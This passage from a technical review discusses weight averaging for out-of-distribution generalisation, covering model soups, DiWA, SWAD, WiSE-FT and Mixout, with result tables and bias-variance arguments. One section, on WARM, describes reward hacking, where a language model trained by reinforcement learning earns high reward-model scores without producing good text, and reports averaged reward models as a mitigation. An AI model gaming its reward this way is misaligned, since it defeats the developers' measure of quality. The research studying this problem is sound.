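| Moving average along one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| Greedy soup | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Uniform soup of 20 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Uniform soup of 60 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

The uniform soup of 20 models scored 2 points higher than the single model. Averaging weights along one run gave 1.5 of those points, and the diversity of separate runs added only the other half point. On VLCS, no method beat the single model by more than half a point.

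The soup beat the ensemble only when the runs started from a classifier trained by linear probing, as one would expect if linear probing keeps the models closer together. When the runs shared a random classifier instead, the uniform soup of 20 models scored 66.8 per cent and the ensemble 67.1.

The soup of 60 combines the runs from three different splits of the training data. Its advantage probably comes more from these splits than from the larger number of models. Models trained on different images should have a lower covariance, whereas going from 20 to 60 models raises (M − 1)/M in the formula used by Ramé's group only from 0.95 to 0.98. The group mainly credit the number of models and name the splits as a further reason. A soup of only five models scored 67.1 per cent, so most of the benefit doesn't require a large search.

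Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and co-authors repeated the comparison with 18 models in *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) and added a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. Their own method, Mixout, needs only one run. At each training step it resets a random 80 or 90 per cent of the weights in the main layers to their pre-trained values and trains only the rest. At test time, the authors use a single network in place of the average over all these random choices, and they justify this with the same Taylor argument.

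| Method | Training cost | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-S/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Prediction ensemble | 18 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Uniform soup | 18 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| High-rate Mixout | about 0.7 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

The soup again did about as well as the ensemble, but it gained only 1.2 points over the single ResNet-50, whose score had a standard error of 0.9. Mixout's lead with ResNet-50 comes entirely from TerraIncognita. On the other four datasets, Mixout averaged 71.8 per cent, compared with 72.3 for the soup and 71.6 for the single model.

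### Model soups on ImageNet

The model soups paper tests the same idea on ImageNet and five of its variants. The table shows the results for 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second-best model | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
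| Ensemble of all models | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the variants, so ID accuracy poorly predicts which run will do well on unfamiliar images. The greedy soup beats the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points on the variants.

Choosing members by their ImageNet accuracy helped on ImageNet but not on its variants, where the uniform soup did slightly better than the greedy soup and the full ensemble did better than the greedy ensemble. When Wortsman and colleagues compared soups and ensembles of random pairs of models, the ensembles tended to do better on ImageNet and the soups on the variants.

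Their largest experiment used 58 versions of ViT-G, a transformer that Google had pre-trained on about three billion labelled images. The greedy soup included 14 of them and reached 90.94 per cent on ImageNet, a record in 2022. It scored 85.0 per cent on the variants, compared with 84.4 for the model with the best validation accuracy and 84.3 for a greedy ensemble. That gain of 0.6 points is much smaller than with the small CLIP model, partly because ViT-G had fewer errors left to correct. The soup removed about 4 per cent of the remaining errors for ViT-G and 6 per cent for CLIP.

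Gains on text were mostly below one point. Across four classification tasks, greedy soups improved on the best single model by 0 to 0.7 points for BERT and 0.1 to 1.4 points for T5. Pre-training data also affected the gains on images. A transformer pre-trained on the larger 22,000-class version of ImageNet gained less from souping than CLIP did.

### Scores with newer pre-trained models

These scores are now useful mainly for comparing methods, because better pre-training has since raised accuracy by far more than averaging did. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports a mean of 69.0 per cent on DomainBed for a CLIP ViT-B/16 without fine-tuning, one point higher than the soup of 60 ResNet-50s. CLIP's 400 million pre-training images probably include many sketches, paintings and clip art, so some of the "unseen" domains are not really new to it.

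Fine-tuning still raises the mean considerably. CLIP-DPR, a method built for CLIP, reaches 77.8 per cent in the same paper. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reaches 79.0 per cent with the same architecture and 70.9 with CLIP's ResNet-50, which scores 62.5 without fine-tuning. Its method merges several models, so researchers have continued to combine weights since the earlier ResNet-50 experiments. However, it beats three other ways of fine-tuning CLIP by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

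*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* also reports that the gains of other leading methods often nearly disappear, or turn into losses, when the pre-trained network is already strong. Its examples, MIRO and RISE, do not average weights. It is an open question whether soups would lose their advantage in the same way, although the ViT-G result suggests that their gain shrinks, at least in percentage points.

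Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same network. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a mean of 59.8 per cent for plain fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 on four DomainBed datasets, leaving out VLCS. On the same four, the single ResNet-50 of Aminbeidokhti's group averages 64.8. This 5-point gap is twice as large as any gain from averaging in the DiWA table. Different training settings probably explain part of the gap. Ramé's group used milder hyperparameters and trained longer on DomainNet, and their plain fine-tuning averaged 64.6 per cent over all five datasets, compared with 63.3 in the DomainBed results they quote.

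### Averaged reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) found in *WARM* that averages and ensembles differ more clearly when some training labels are wrong. They studied reward models, which score the output of a language model. Developers fine-tune a reward model on pairs of texts in which a judge has marked the better one, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards higher scores. As training goes on, the language model's texts become less like those the reward model learned from, and some get high scores without being good, which is called reward hacking.

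WARM (weight averaged reward models) replaces the single reward model with a uniform soup. The runs start from the same pre-trained language model and a shared linear probe, and differ in data order, learning rate and dropout. The researchers also started runs from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning stage, which made the models more diverse but kept them linearly connected.

The task was to judge summaries of online posts, and a larger language model provided the labels. The OOD test set contained 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models. With the original labels, weight averages and ensembles of two reward models were almost equally accurate at every mixing ratio.

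Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of the training labels. The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples, about as good or better on ID validation data, and better on the OOD test. They describe the OOD advantage as large, but in the example they plot, the accuracies of the average, the ensemble and both members all lie within about one percentage point.

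A simplified two-layer model suggests why this happens. Suppose that each run learns feature j with probability p_j, and that a feature affects the output only if both the featurizer and the classifier use it. Within a single run the two always agree, so an ensemble of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p_j. A weight average combines the featurizers and classifiers separately, and the feature's weight becomes

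p_j × p_j = p_j².

If 90 per cent of runs learn one feature and 10 per cent learn another, the ensemble weights them by 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Weight averaging squares these values to 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. With L layers, the exponent would be L instead of 2. Rare features include those a run needs to memorise a wrong label, so weight averaging suppresses memorisation.

This result doesn't conflict with the Taylor argument, because runs that learn different features in this all-or-nothing way are not close together in weight space. The result also means that averaging suppresses useful features that few runs discover. Shortcuts that every run learns survive, as they did in the experiments of Zaman's group. Ramé's group liken features that all runs share to causes that hold in every domain, but the comparison doesn't hold for these shortcuts.

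In an experiment with Mixout, averaging weights also had an advantage only on unfamiliar data. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues sampled many of the partly reset networks that Mixout trains and averaged their outputs. On the training domains of OfficeHome, about 50 samples matched the single network with averaged weights. On the unseen art domain, that network was still about one point ahead of 100 samples. The samples also disagreed on more images there, 43 per cent compared with 28 per cent on the training domains. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues suspect that each sample lacks some rarely used weights that matter for unfamiliar images. *WARM* instead explains the benefit of averaging as the weakening of what is rare.

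WARM's largest gains came in reinforcement learning. A language model trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The same large model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so the result measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not raise the best score, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

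The averages also beat ensembles, but Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two reward models because larger ones took too much compute to run. The comparison also leaves out an advantage that ensembles have over a single averaged model. Developers can use disagreement between an ensemble's members to identify texts that they score unreliably, and lower the reward for those texts.

Researchers also average the weights of language models trained by reinforcement learning, as in WARP (2024). *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which cites WARP, uses extrapolation in weight space to control the behaviour of language models trained by reinforcement learning to write code. Extrapolation extends the line between two models past one of its ends, where the reasons for expecting a weight average to work no longer apply.

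## Which kinds of distribution shift averaging helps with

Averaging lowers variance and leaves bias unchanged, so its value on an unseen domain depends on how large the variance is there. In the earlier example, where variance made up almost half of the expected error, averaging 20 models cut that error by about a quarter. Suppose instead that bias² is 0.30, the variance 0.02 and the covariance 0.015. One model then has an expected error of 0.320, and the average of 20 has

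0.30 + 0.02/20 + (19/20) × 0.015 ≈ 0.315.

That is a reduction of less than 2 per cent, and averaging more models would barely increase it. Ramé and colleagues argue that the first case is typical when the inputs change between training and test, and the second when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

### Covariate shift and correlation shift

Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs and p(y | x) the probability that label y is right for input x. Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Training a model on photographs and testing it on sketches is an example, since a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". Under *correlation shift*, p(y | x) changes.

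*OoD-Bench* (2021) measures both kinds of shift in existing datasets, which it calls diversity shift and correlation shift. One kind dominates in most datasets, and most algorithms handle one kind better than the other. According to Ramé's group, who cite this work, diversity shift dominates in all five DomainBed datasets that consist of real images. Good scores on those datasets are therefore evidence mainly about how well a method handles diversity shift.

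Ramé and colleagues use "diversity shift" as another name for covariate shift, but *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the term more broadly. It defines correlation shift by spurious correlations that change or reverse at test time.

By the strict definition, the cow on the beach is a case of covariate shift, although the broken link between cows and grass makes it sound like correlation shift. The whole photograph shows a cow whichever domain it comes from, so p(y | x) has not changed, only the kind of photograph. A model that relies on grass will still fail on it every time, so covariate shift can cause bias as well as variance.

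### Where bias comes from

The first of two propositions in the DiWA paper splits the bias on an unseen domain into two parts. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the correct answers for x in the training and test domains, assuming labels without noise, and let f̄(x) be the mean prediction over all possible training runs. Then

bias² ≈ ∫_seen (f_T − f_S)² p_T(x) dx + ∫_unseen (f_T − f̄)² p_T(x) dx,

where p_T is the distribution of test inputs. The first integral covers test inputs that could also have occurred in training, and it measures correlation shift. With labels coded as 0 and 1, it equals 0.30 if the right label has switched for 30 per cent of the test inputs, as in the example above. The second integral covers inputs outside the training range, which Ramé and colleagues call support mismatch.

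The formula assumes a small ID bias, meaning that the mean prediction is nearly right wherever training inputs can occur. Without this assumption, the formula has two more terms, the ID bias itself and an interaction, which can be negative if the model's ID errors point in the same direction as the shift.

A large network trained with sensible hyperparameters on plenty of representative data plausibly has a small ID bias. In *SWAD*'s experiments, plain fine-tuning reached 96.6 per cent on PACS's ID test images, which leaves little room for bias. On VLCS, even the SWAD average reached only 86.1 per cent, though variance and ambiguous labels may explain part of that error. Ramé's group concede that the assumption of small ID bias may fail for the moving average, which includes very early checkpoints.

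The second integral is a more serious limitation. Hardly any painting could pass for a product photograph, so in most DomainBed tests nearly all the inputs fall outside the training range. For those inputs the proposition is only the definition of bias and can't be used to predict its size. So correlation shift produces bias but isn't needed for the bias to be large. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pre-training can help, because a painting whose pixels are outside the training range may have features inside it.

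### Where variance comes from

The second proposition treats the network as a kernel method, which makes predictions from the similarity K(x, x′) between a new input and each training input. Very wide networks can behave this way, with a similarity measure that their initial weights determine. Ramé's group then use the variance formula for Gaussian processes, a standard probabilistic kernel method:

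var(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(x, X)ᵀ,

where X is the set of training inputs. No labels appear in the formula, which is why it connects variance with changes in the inputs alone.

They also assume that training examples interact weakly. Each has the same similarity λ to itself and almost none to the others, which simplifies the formula to

var(x) ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λ) Σ_i K(x, x_i)².

For example, let K(x, x) and λ both be 1. A test image with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two training images, and zero to the rest, has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.39. If the two similarities are 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.95. The variance is zero on a training image. Fitting the training data constrains predictions less on inputs that are less similar to that data, so separate runs can disagree more on those inputs.

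The average variance over a fixed test set grows with the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* between the training and test inputs. This discrepancy measures the distance between two collections by comparing similarities within each one to similarities across them.

These assumptions are harder to justify for a fine-tuned network. Kernel behaviour requires the network to be nearly linear in its weights, but the last features of the chest X-ray networks that Neyshabur's group studied changed almost completely. Extreme hyperparameters also made the weight average and the ensemble differ widely, which could not happen if the network were exactly linear in its weights.

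Another problem is that the proposition also fixes the training data and the initial weights. Under those conditions, a network that was exactly linear in its weights and trained to zero squared error would learn the same function whatever the order of the examples. The variation between real fine-tuning runs must therefore come from things the formula leaves out, such as early stopping, dropout, random image augmentation and features that change during training.

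To support the assumption of weak interaction, Ramé and colleagues cite observations of networks at initialisation. They acknowledge that the similarities form blocks after training, and they only sketch how the proof might extend to that case. A pre-trained network probably has such blocks from the start, since it already produces similar features for two photographs of dogs. But the general formula does not depend on this assumption, and it still gives lower variance near the training data. The proposition is better read as an argument for a tendency than as a way to calculate the variance of a fine-tuned ResNet.

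### How much of the error is variance

Neither proposition shows whether bias or variance is larger on a given domain. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the usual drop in accuracy on OOD data mainly to higher bias. It also reports that deeper networks tend to have lower bias and higher variance. If that holds on unseen domains, averaging can help deep networks more than shallow ones.

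This is consistent with the fourth premise because the gain from averaging depends on the difference between variance and covariance, however large the bias is. Averaging can therefore help even when variance is the smaller part of the error, though if bias is high, much of the error remains.

The accuracy figures fit this weaker version of the premise. On the art domain of OfficeHome, averaging 20 models removed about 12 per cent of the single model's errors, and averaging 60 removed about 13 per cent. With so many models the variance/M term is almost zero, so most of the remaining error is probably bias or covariance. This estimate is rough, because accuracy is not squared error and the single model was the best of 20 on validation data rather than a typical run. The claim by Ramé's group that variance dominates under diversity shift still looks too strong, although there is enough variance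 to make averaging worthwhile.

### Digits with misleading colours

Ramé and colleagues tested averaging under correlation shift on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled as low or high. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that recognises shapes perfectly can score at most about 75 per cent. Each digit also has one of two colours. The colour agrees with the label on 90 per cent of the images in one domain, 80 per cent in the second and only 10 per cent in the third.

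The third domain, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed, is the main test. A model trained on the other two domains can reach 85 per cent accuracy on them by using colour alone, but the same rule scores 10 per cent on the third. When the reversed domain is part of the training data, colour predicts the label correctly only about half the time, so the model has to learn shapes.

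The table compares the usual selection on validation images from the training domains with selection on images from the test domain. Fishr penalises differences between domains in how the gradients vary.

| Method | Reversed domain, training-domain selection (%) | Mean of three, training-domain selection (%) | Reversed domain, test-domain selection (%) | Mean of three, test-domain selection (%) |
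|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 10.3 | 51.7 | 21.5 | 55.7 |
| Moving average along one run | 10.0 | 50.3 | 10.2 | 50.4 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| Greedy average | 10.0 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 55.7 |
| Uniform average of 20 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 10.6 | 50.8 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 68.8 |

With training-domain selection, every method, including Fishr, scored about 10 per cent on the reversed domain, as would a model that uses only the colour. Test-domain selection shows that Fishr can produce models that largely ignore the colour, but finding those models requires labelled images from the test domain. The uniform average gained nothing from those images because it includes every run. The greedy average scored the same as the single model, perhaps because it kept only one run on this domain.

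These were small convolutional networks without pre-training, unlike the fine-tuned models in the rest of the DiWA experiments. Their weights may not have been compatible, so the failure of the weight average does not by itself test the fourth premise. The prediction ensemble is better evidence because it does not need compatible weights and failed just as badly. The runs shared the same mistake, so combining them did not remove it. Poor compatibility may instead explain a smaller drop on the domain with 90 per cent agreement, where the uniform average scored 69.1 per cent, the ensemble 71.0 and the single model 71.5.

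Shortcuts in natural images may vary more from run to run. If only some runs rely on a shortcut, part of the resulting error is variance, and averaging can reduce that part, as it did for the different shortcuts that Zaman's group planted. In *SWAD*'s test on ImageNet objects with misleading backgrounds, averaging along one run raised the score from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent, a real gain that still leaves most of the problem unsolved. WiSE-FT mixes in a model that never trained on the target data, so it does not depend on the runs differing in their shortcuts.

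### Flat minima as a rival explanation

The main alternative to the variance account is that averaging helps by finding flatter minima. On this account, a shift in the data moves the loss surface, and a model in the middle of a wide flat region is more likely to keep a low loss than one at the edge.

*SWAD* supports this with a bound on the loss in the test domain. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with high probability,

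L_T(θ) < max_{‖Δ‖ ≤ γ} L_S(θ + Δ) + ½D + C.

The first term is the highest training loss within distance γ of the weights, which is low only if the minimum is deep and flat. D is the mean divergence between each training domain and the test domain, and C depends on the number of weights and training examples. The bound assumes a single labelling rule for all domains, so it leaves out correlation shift, although one could add a term for it.

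The bound is too loose to predict real accuracies. D reaches its maximum of 2 when the domains share no inputs, which is roughly the case for photographs and sketches. The middle term is then 1, the maximum loss. C loosens the bound even more. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and about 10,000 training images, the number of weights alone would make C about 40 if γ were half the diameter of the weight space under consideration.

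The measurements in *SWAD* are more persuasive than the bound. On PACS, the paper measures flatness by comparing each model's loss with the loss at 100 random points a fixed distance away. The SWAD average was the flattest in every experiment. Maps of the loss around three checkpoints from one run show the checkpoints near the edge of a low-loss region and their average near the centre, on both the training domains and the test domain.

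Ramé and colleagues object that the flatness and divergence terms in the bound do not interact. Extra flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent, so the bound cannot explain why averaging should help more on unseen domains.

Their other objection comes from *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which trains for flatness directly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. On OfficeHome, SAM's minima were at least about as flat as the moving average's, on both the training domains and the unseen art domain. The table gives the accuracy on the art domain.

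| Models combined | Ordinary training (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Greedy average | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Uniform average of 20 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Uniform average of 60 | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM gained 0.6 points and averaging 20 models gained 4.4, but using both did slightly worse than averaging alone. Combining SAM with the moving average gave the flattest minima but lower accuracy than the moving average alone. This pattern fits the variance account, because Ramé's group found that checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar errors than checkpoints from an ordinary run, so averaging them cancels less of the error.

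*SWAD* reports similar results and also suggests reduced diversity as the reason. Across the five DomainBed datasets, SWAD's weight averaging raised mean accuracy from 63.3 to 66.9 per cent with ordinary training, but only from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent with SAM. About two thirds of the 1.4-point gap between the averaged models comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM did worse than ordinary training even without averaging.

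### The case for flatness

The best reply to the SAM objection is that "flat" has several meanings. Ramé and colleagues measured the total curvature at the minimum, whereas *SWAD* measured how much the loss rises at a distance from the minimum in random directions, and found its averaged models flatter than SAM's. SAM targets the rise in loss in the single worst direction. A model can be flat by one measure and less flat by another, and the two comparisons also used different datasets. SAM may therefore not be a fair test of the kind of flatness that averaging produces.

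It is also unclear whether SAM and averaging always conflict. Xu reports that combining them improved OOD results on digits, VLCS and PACS, although SAM lowered the SWAD average on VLCS and PACS.

Newer work supports a link between flatness and OOD accuracy, though most of it doesn't use weight averaging. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared eight versions of SAM with Adam, a standard optimiser, on four small datasets. Original SAM raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points, a reported relative gain of 4.76 per cent. Most of the gain came from digits with brighter pixels at test time, where accuracy rose from 85.0 to 93.9 per cent. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, it rose only from 25.3 to 26.1 per cent. Choosing the best SAM version for each dataset gives a relative gain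 of 8 per cent.

The networks were small and not pre-trained, and the SAM runs used a learning rate ten times that of the Adam baseline, so flatness may not explain the whole difference. Schapiro and Zhao also cite evidence that low sharpness does not explain all of SAM's benefit.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) partly answers the objection that flatness does not interact with the shift. It uses the curvature of the loss to bound how much the loss can differ between a training example and similar inputs. In principle, this connects flatness in the weights with stability when the inputs change.

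Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested flatness in a more controlled way in *SAM-on-the-Curve*. They trained curved paths between the same kinds of independently trained image classifiers, with and without a SAM penalty along the curve. Under severe blur, which is a covariate shift, the midpoint of the flatter path was up to 6.09 percentage points more accurate. The networks at the ends of the two paths were equally varied, so diversity between them cannot easily explain the gain. But the midpoint of a trained curve is not a weight average, and the experiment shows only that flatness can help with blurred images, not that it is why soups work.

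The flatness and variance explanations are compatible, and nobody has separated their effects for much of the DomainBed gain. Most of that gain came from averaging weights along one run, which both flattens the minimum and cancels some variance. The variance explanation works better for models from separate runs, because it explains why averaging more diverse models gives a larger gain and why averaging SAM models, which are flatter but more similar, gives a smaller one. It also predicts the failure on ColoredMNIST, which a bound that assumes a single labelling rule cannot cover.

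### Why familiar data is a poor guide

If variance is lower near the training data, averaging should raise accuracy by fewer points on ID data than on OOD data. *Model Ratatouille* reports this pattern on OfficeHome, where the models also disagree less on ID images. The PACS results in *SWAD* also show a smaller ID gain from averaging weights along a single training run.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
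|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

SWAD gained 1.1 points on ID data and 1.8 on OOD data, but it removed a third of the ID errors and only an eighth of the OOD errors. This would be expected if most of the extra error on an unseen domain is bias. For the small CLIP model of Wortsman's group, the greedy soup removed a larger share of the errors OOD than ID, about 6 per cent on the ImageNet variants and less than 4 per cent on ImageNet itself.

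CutMix and SWAD were almost equally accurate on ID data but 3.3 points apart on OOD data. Ramé and colleagues also found that ID accuracy did not track OOD accuracy when they averaged eight models and varied how many had first trained on another dataset. This is because mixing starting points can lower ID accuracy while adding diversity that improves OOD accuracy. They contrast this result with Miller and co-authors' earlier finding that the two usually rise together, and with advice to improve OOD accuracy mainly by reducing ID error.

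ColoredMNIST shows how model selection on in-distribution data can favour the wrong model. On validation images from the two training domains, a model that predicts from colour scores about 85 per cent, while one that predicts from shape scores at most 75 per cent. The usual rule of choosing the highest validation accuracy therefore selects the colour-based model, which will fail on the domain where the relationship between colour and label is reversed.

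Under covariate shift, selecting which runs to average can remove bad ones, but it also leaves fewer and more similar models. On TerraIncognita, the greedy DiWA average beat the uniform one by 50.5 to 48.9 per cent when the runs started from a random classifier, because some of those runs were poor. For model ratatouille, the uniform average beat the greedy one by 51.8 to 49.2 per cent, which Ramé's group attribute to the greedy rule keeping only a few runs.

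## Interpolating between a fine-tuned model and its pre-trained start

Fine-tuning can make a model worse on images it used to handle well. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 86.2 per cent but lowered its mean accuracy on the five ImageNet variants from 73.3 to 68.6 per cent. WiSE-FT, the method from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recovers this loss by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones.

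### The steps for CLIP

CLIP is pre-trained so that its image encoder g and text encoder h give similar outputs for an image and its caption. To classify images without fine-tuning, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and uses h's outputs for these captions as the columns of a classifier matrix W₀. The class scores for an image x are then g(x)ᵀ W₀. The pre-trained end of the line, θ₀, consists of W₀ and the weights of g. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all of these weights on the target task to give the other end, θ₁, and WiSE-FT uses the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

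Since fine-tuning starts from W₀ rather than from a random classifier, the two ends have classifiers that are likely to be compatible.

A cheaper version trains only the classifier and leaves the encoder alone. The scores are then linear in the trained weights:

g(x)ᵀ [(1 − α) W₀ + α W₁] = (1 − α) g(x)ᵀ W₀ + α g(x)ᵀ W₁.

In this case the weight average and the prediction ensemble are the same function. When all the layers change, the method depends on the two models being connected.

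### Accuracy along the line

The table gives the accuracy of the ViT-L/14 in per cent when fine-tuning changed all its weights.

| α | ImageNet | Mean of five variants | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 68.5 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 |
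| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 86.1 | 75.2 | 68.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 |

At α = 0.5, the model is 8.3 points better on the variants than the fine-tuned model and 3.6 points better than the pre-trained one. It also beats the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet, the fine-tuning task. The paper's headline gain of 4 to 6 points on the variants is relative to earlier published methods.

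Whether interpolation appears to help can depend on which model it is compared with. On YTBB-Robust, a test with video frames, WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 scored 23.2 points above the fine-tuned model but 6.1 points below the pre-trained one. Even with the best α, it beat the pre-trained model by only 0.2 points. WiSE-FT also beat ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam, where CLIP does poorly without fine-tuning.

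On ImageNet and all five variants, accuracy at every α was at least as high as the α-weighted average of the two endpoint models' accuracies. Ramé's group later used this condition as a strict test of connectivity. At the midpoint, accuracy on the variants was almost 6 points higher than the endpoint average of 71.0 per cent.

### Choosing α without OOD data

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* recommends α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain. For the ViT-L/14, the single α with the best mean score across the variants was 0.35, which scored only half a point higher than 0.5. The gap was also half a point for ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model. However, the recommendation is based partly on OOD data, because it draws on results from these same variants.

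Choosing α by in-distribution accuracy would be worse than using the default. The ViT-B/16 was most accurate on ImageNet, at 82.6 per cent, with α between 0.65 and 0.75, but its accuracy on the variants was 1.6 to 3.2 points lower in that range than at the default.

The best α depends on the distribution shift, and may also depend on the pre-trained model. For the larger model, it was 0.5 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but 0.2 to 0.3 on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. For a transformer pre-trained on Google's labelled photographs, α = 0.8 raised accuracy on the variants by 2.2 points and lowered it on ImageNet by at most 0.2. An engineer who has even a few labelled images from the new domain can use them to compare values of α without further training.

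Interpolation also makes the fine-tuning settings matter less. Models fine-tuned at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ were only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on the shifted data. With WiSE-FT, even the higher rate gave good results on both. The only alternative tested that matched the best points on the WiSE-FT line was a moving average of the weights during training, which is also a form of weight averaging. Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights fell short, as did varying the other training settings.

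### Different errors and different confidence

The variance formula from the DiWA paper does not cover this case directly, because it assumes the averaged models share the same bias. A pre-trained and a fine-tuned model learned from different data, and their biases can partly cancel. If the correct output is 1 and the two models tend to give 1.2 and 0.6, their average gives 0.9, which is closer to 1 than either.

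For averaging to improve classification, the models need to err on different images, and the correct model should determine the averaged prediction when they disagree. A model's influence on the averaged scores depends on its margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest score. Suppose the pre-trained model gives a sketch of a guitar a score of 6 for "guitar" and 3 for "violin", while the fine-tuned model gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3.5, so the averaged prediction is "guitar", because the pre-trained model's margin of 3 is larger than the fine-tuned model's margin of 1.

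The WiSE-FT paper checked this for the version that trains only the classifier. The two models made different errors. The pre-trained model had the wider margin under distribution shift, and the fine-tuned model did on ImageNet. When they disagreed, the averaged model's prediction more often matched the pre-trained model's on every variant except ImageNetV2. These results are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show that the more confident model is usually right about a particular image.

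### Images that both models get wrong

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan et al., 2024) found that WiSE-FT correctly classifies many images that both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models misclassify, so averaging must do more than settle disagreements in favour of the better model. The paper sorted the images of ImageNet and its variants by which of the three models (pre-trained, fine-tuned and averaged) classified them correctly. On every dataset, the averaged model misclassified about 0.5 per cent of the images when both original models were right. Considerably more images were classified correctly by the averaged model alone, especially on the variants.

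On ImageNet-R, the averaged model got some images right that both original models got wrong, and got others wrong that both got right. The first group exceeded the second by more images than the averaged model's total gain over the better of the two originals. That gain was 1.1 points for the ViT-B/16 in the main comparison, so the first group was probably more than 1.6 per cent of all the images. On images that only one original model got right, the averaged model therefore did worse than the better original.

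Lin and colleagues explain the rescues by *spurious features*, which correlate with a class in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. *Invariant features*, such as an animal's shape, correlate with the class everywhere. In their example, dogs in the training data are black and indoors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur.

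| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two models make different errors, so averaging halves each misleading score and leaves the score for "dog" unchanged.

### A vote with many weak features

Their mathematical model treats this as a vote among three classes, in which each feature a model has learned casts one vote. Invariant features always vote for the right class. In the test domain, each spurious feature independently breaks with probability p and then votes for one of the three classes at random, so it votes for any particular wrong class with probability p/3.

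Take a model with two invariant and three spurious features. It errs if all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If they all vote wrongly but split two to one, the right class ties with a wrong one at two votes each. That has probability 6(p/3)³, and the model loses half of the ties. The total error is

5(p/3)³ = 5p³/27.

At p = 0.9 this is 13.5 per cent. (The paper's proposition gives p³/9, but its simulations agree with 5p³/27.)

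Now average it with a second model that has learned two other invariant features and three other spurious ones. The right class starts with four votes, so a wrong class needs at least four of the six spurious votes even to tie. The error falls to

2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729,

or 2.7 per cent at p = 0.9. The model assumes unlimited training data, so none of this gain comes from smoothing out noise in a finite sample.

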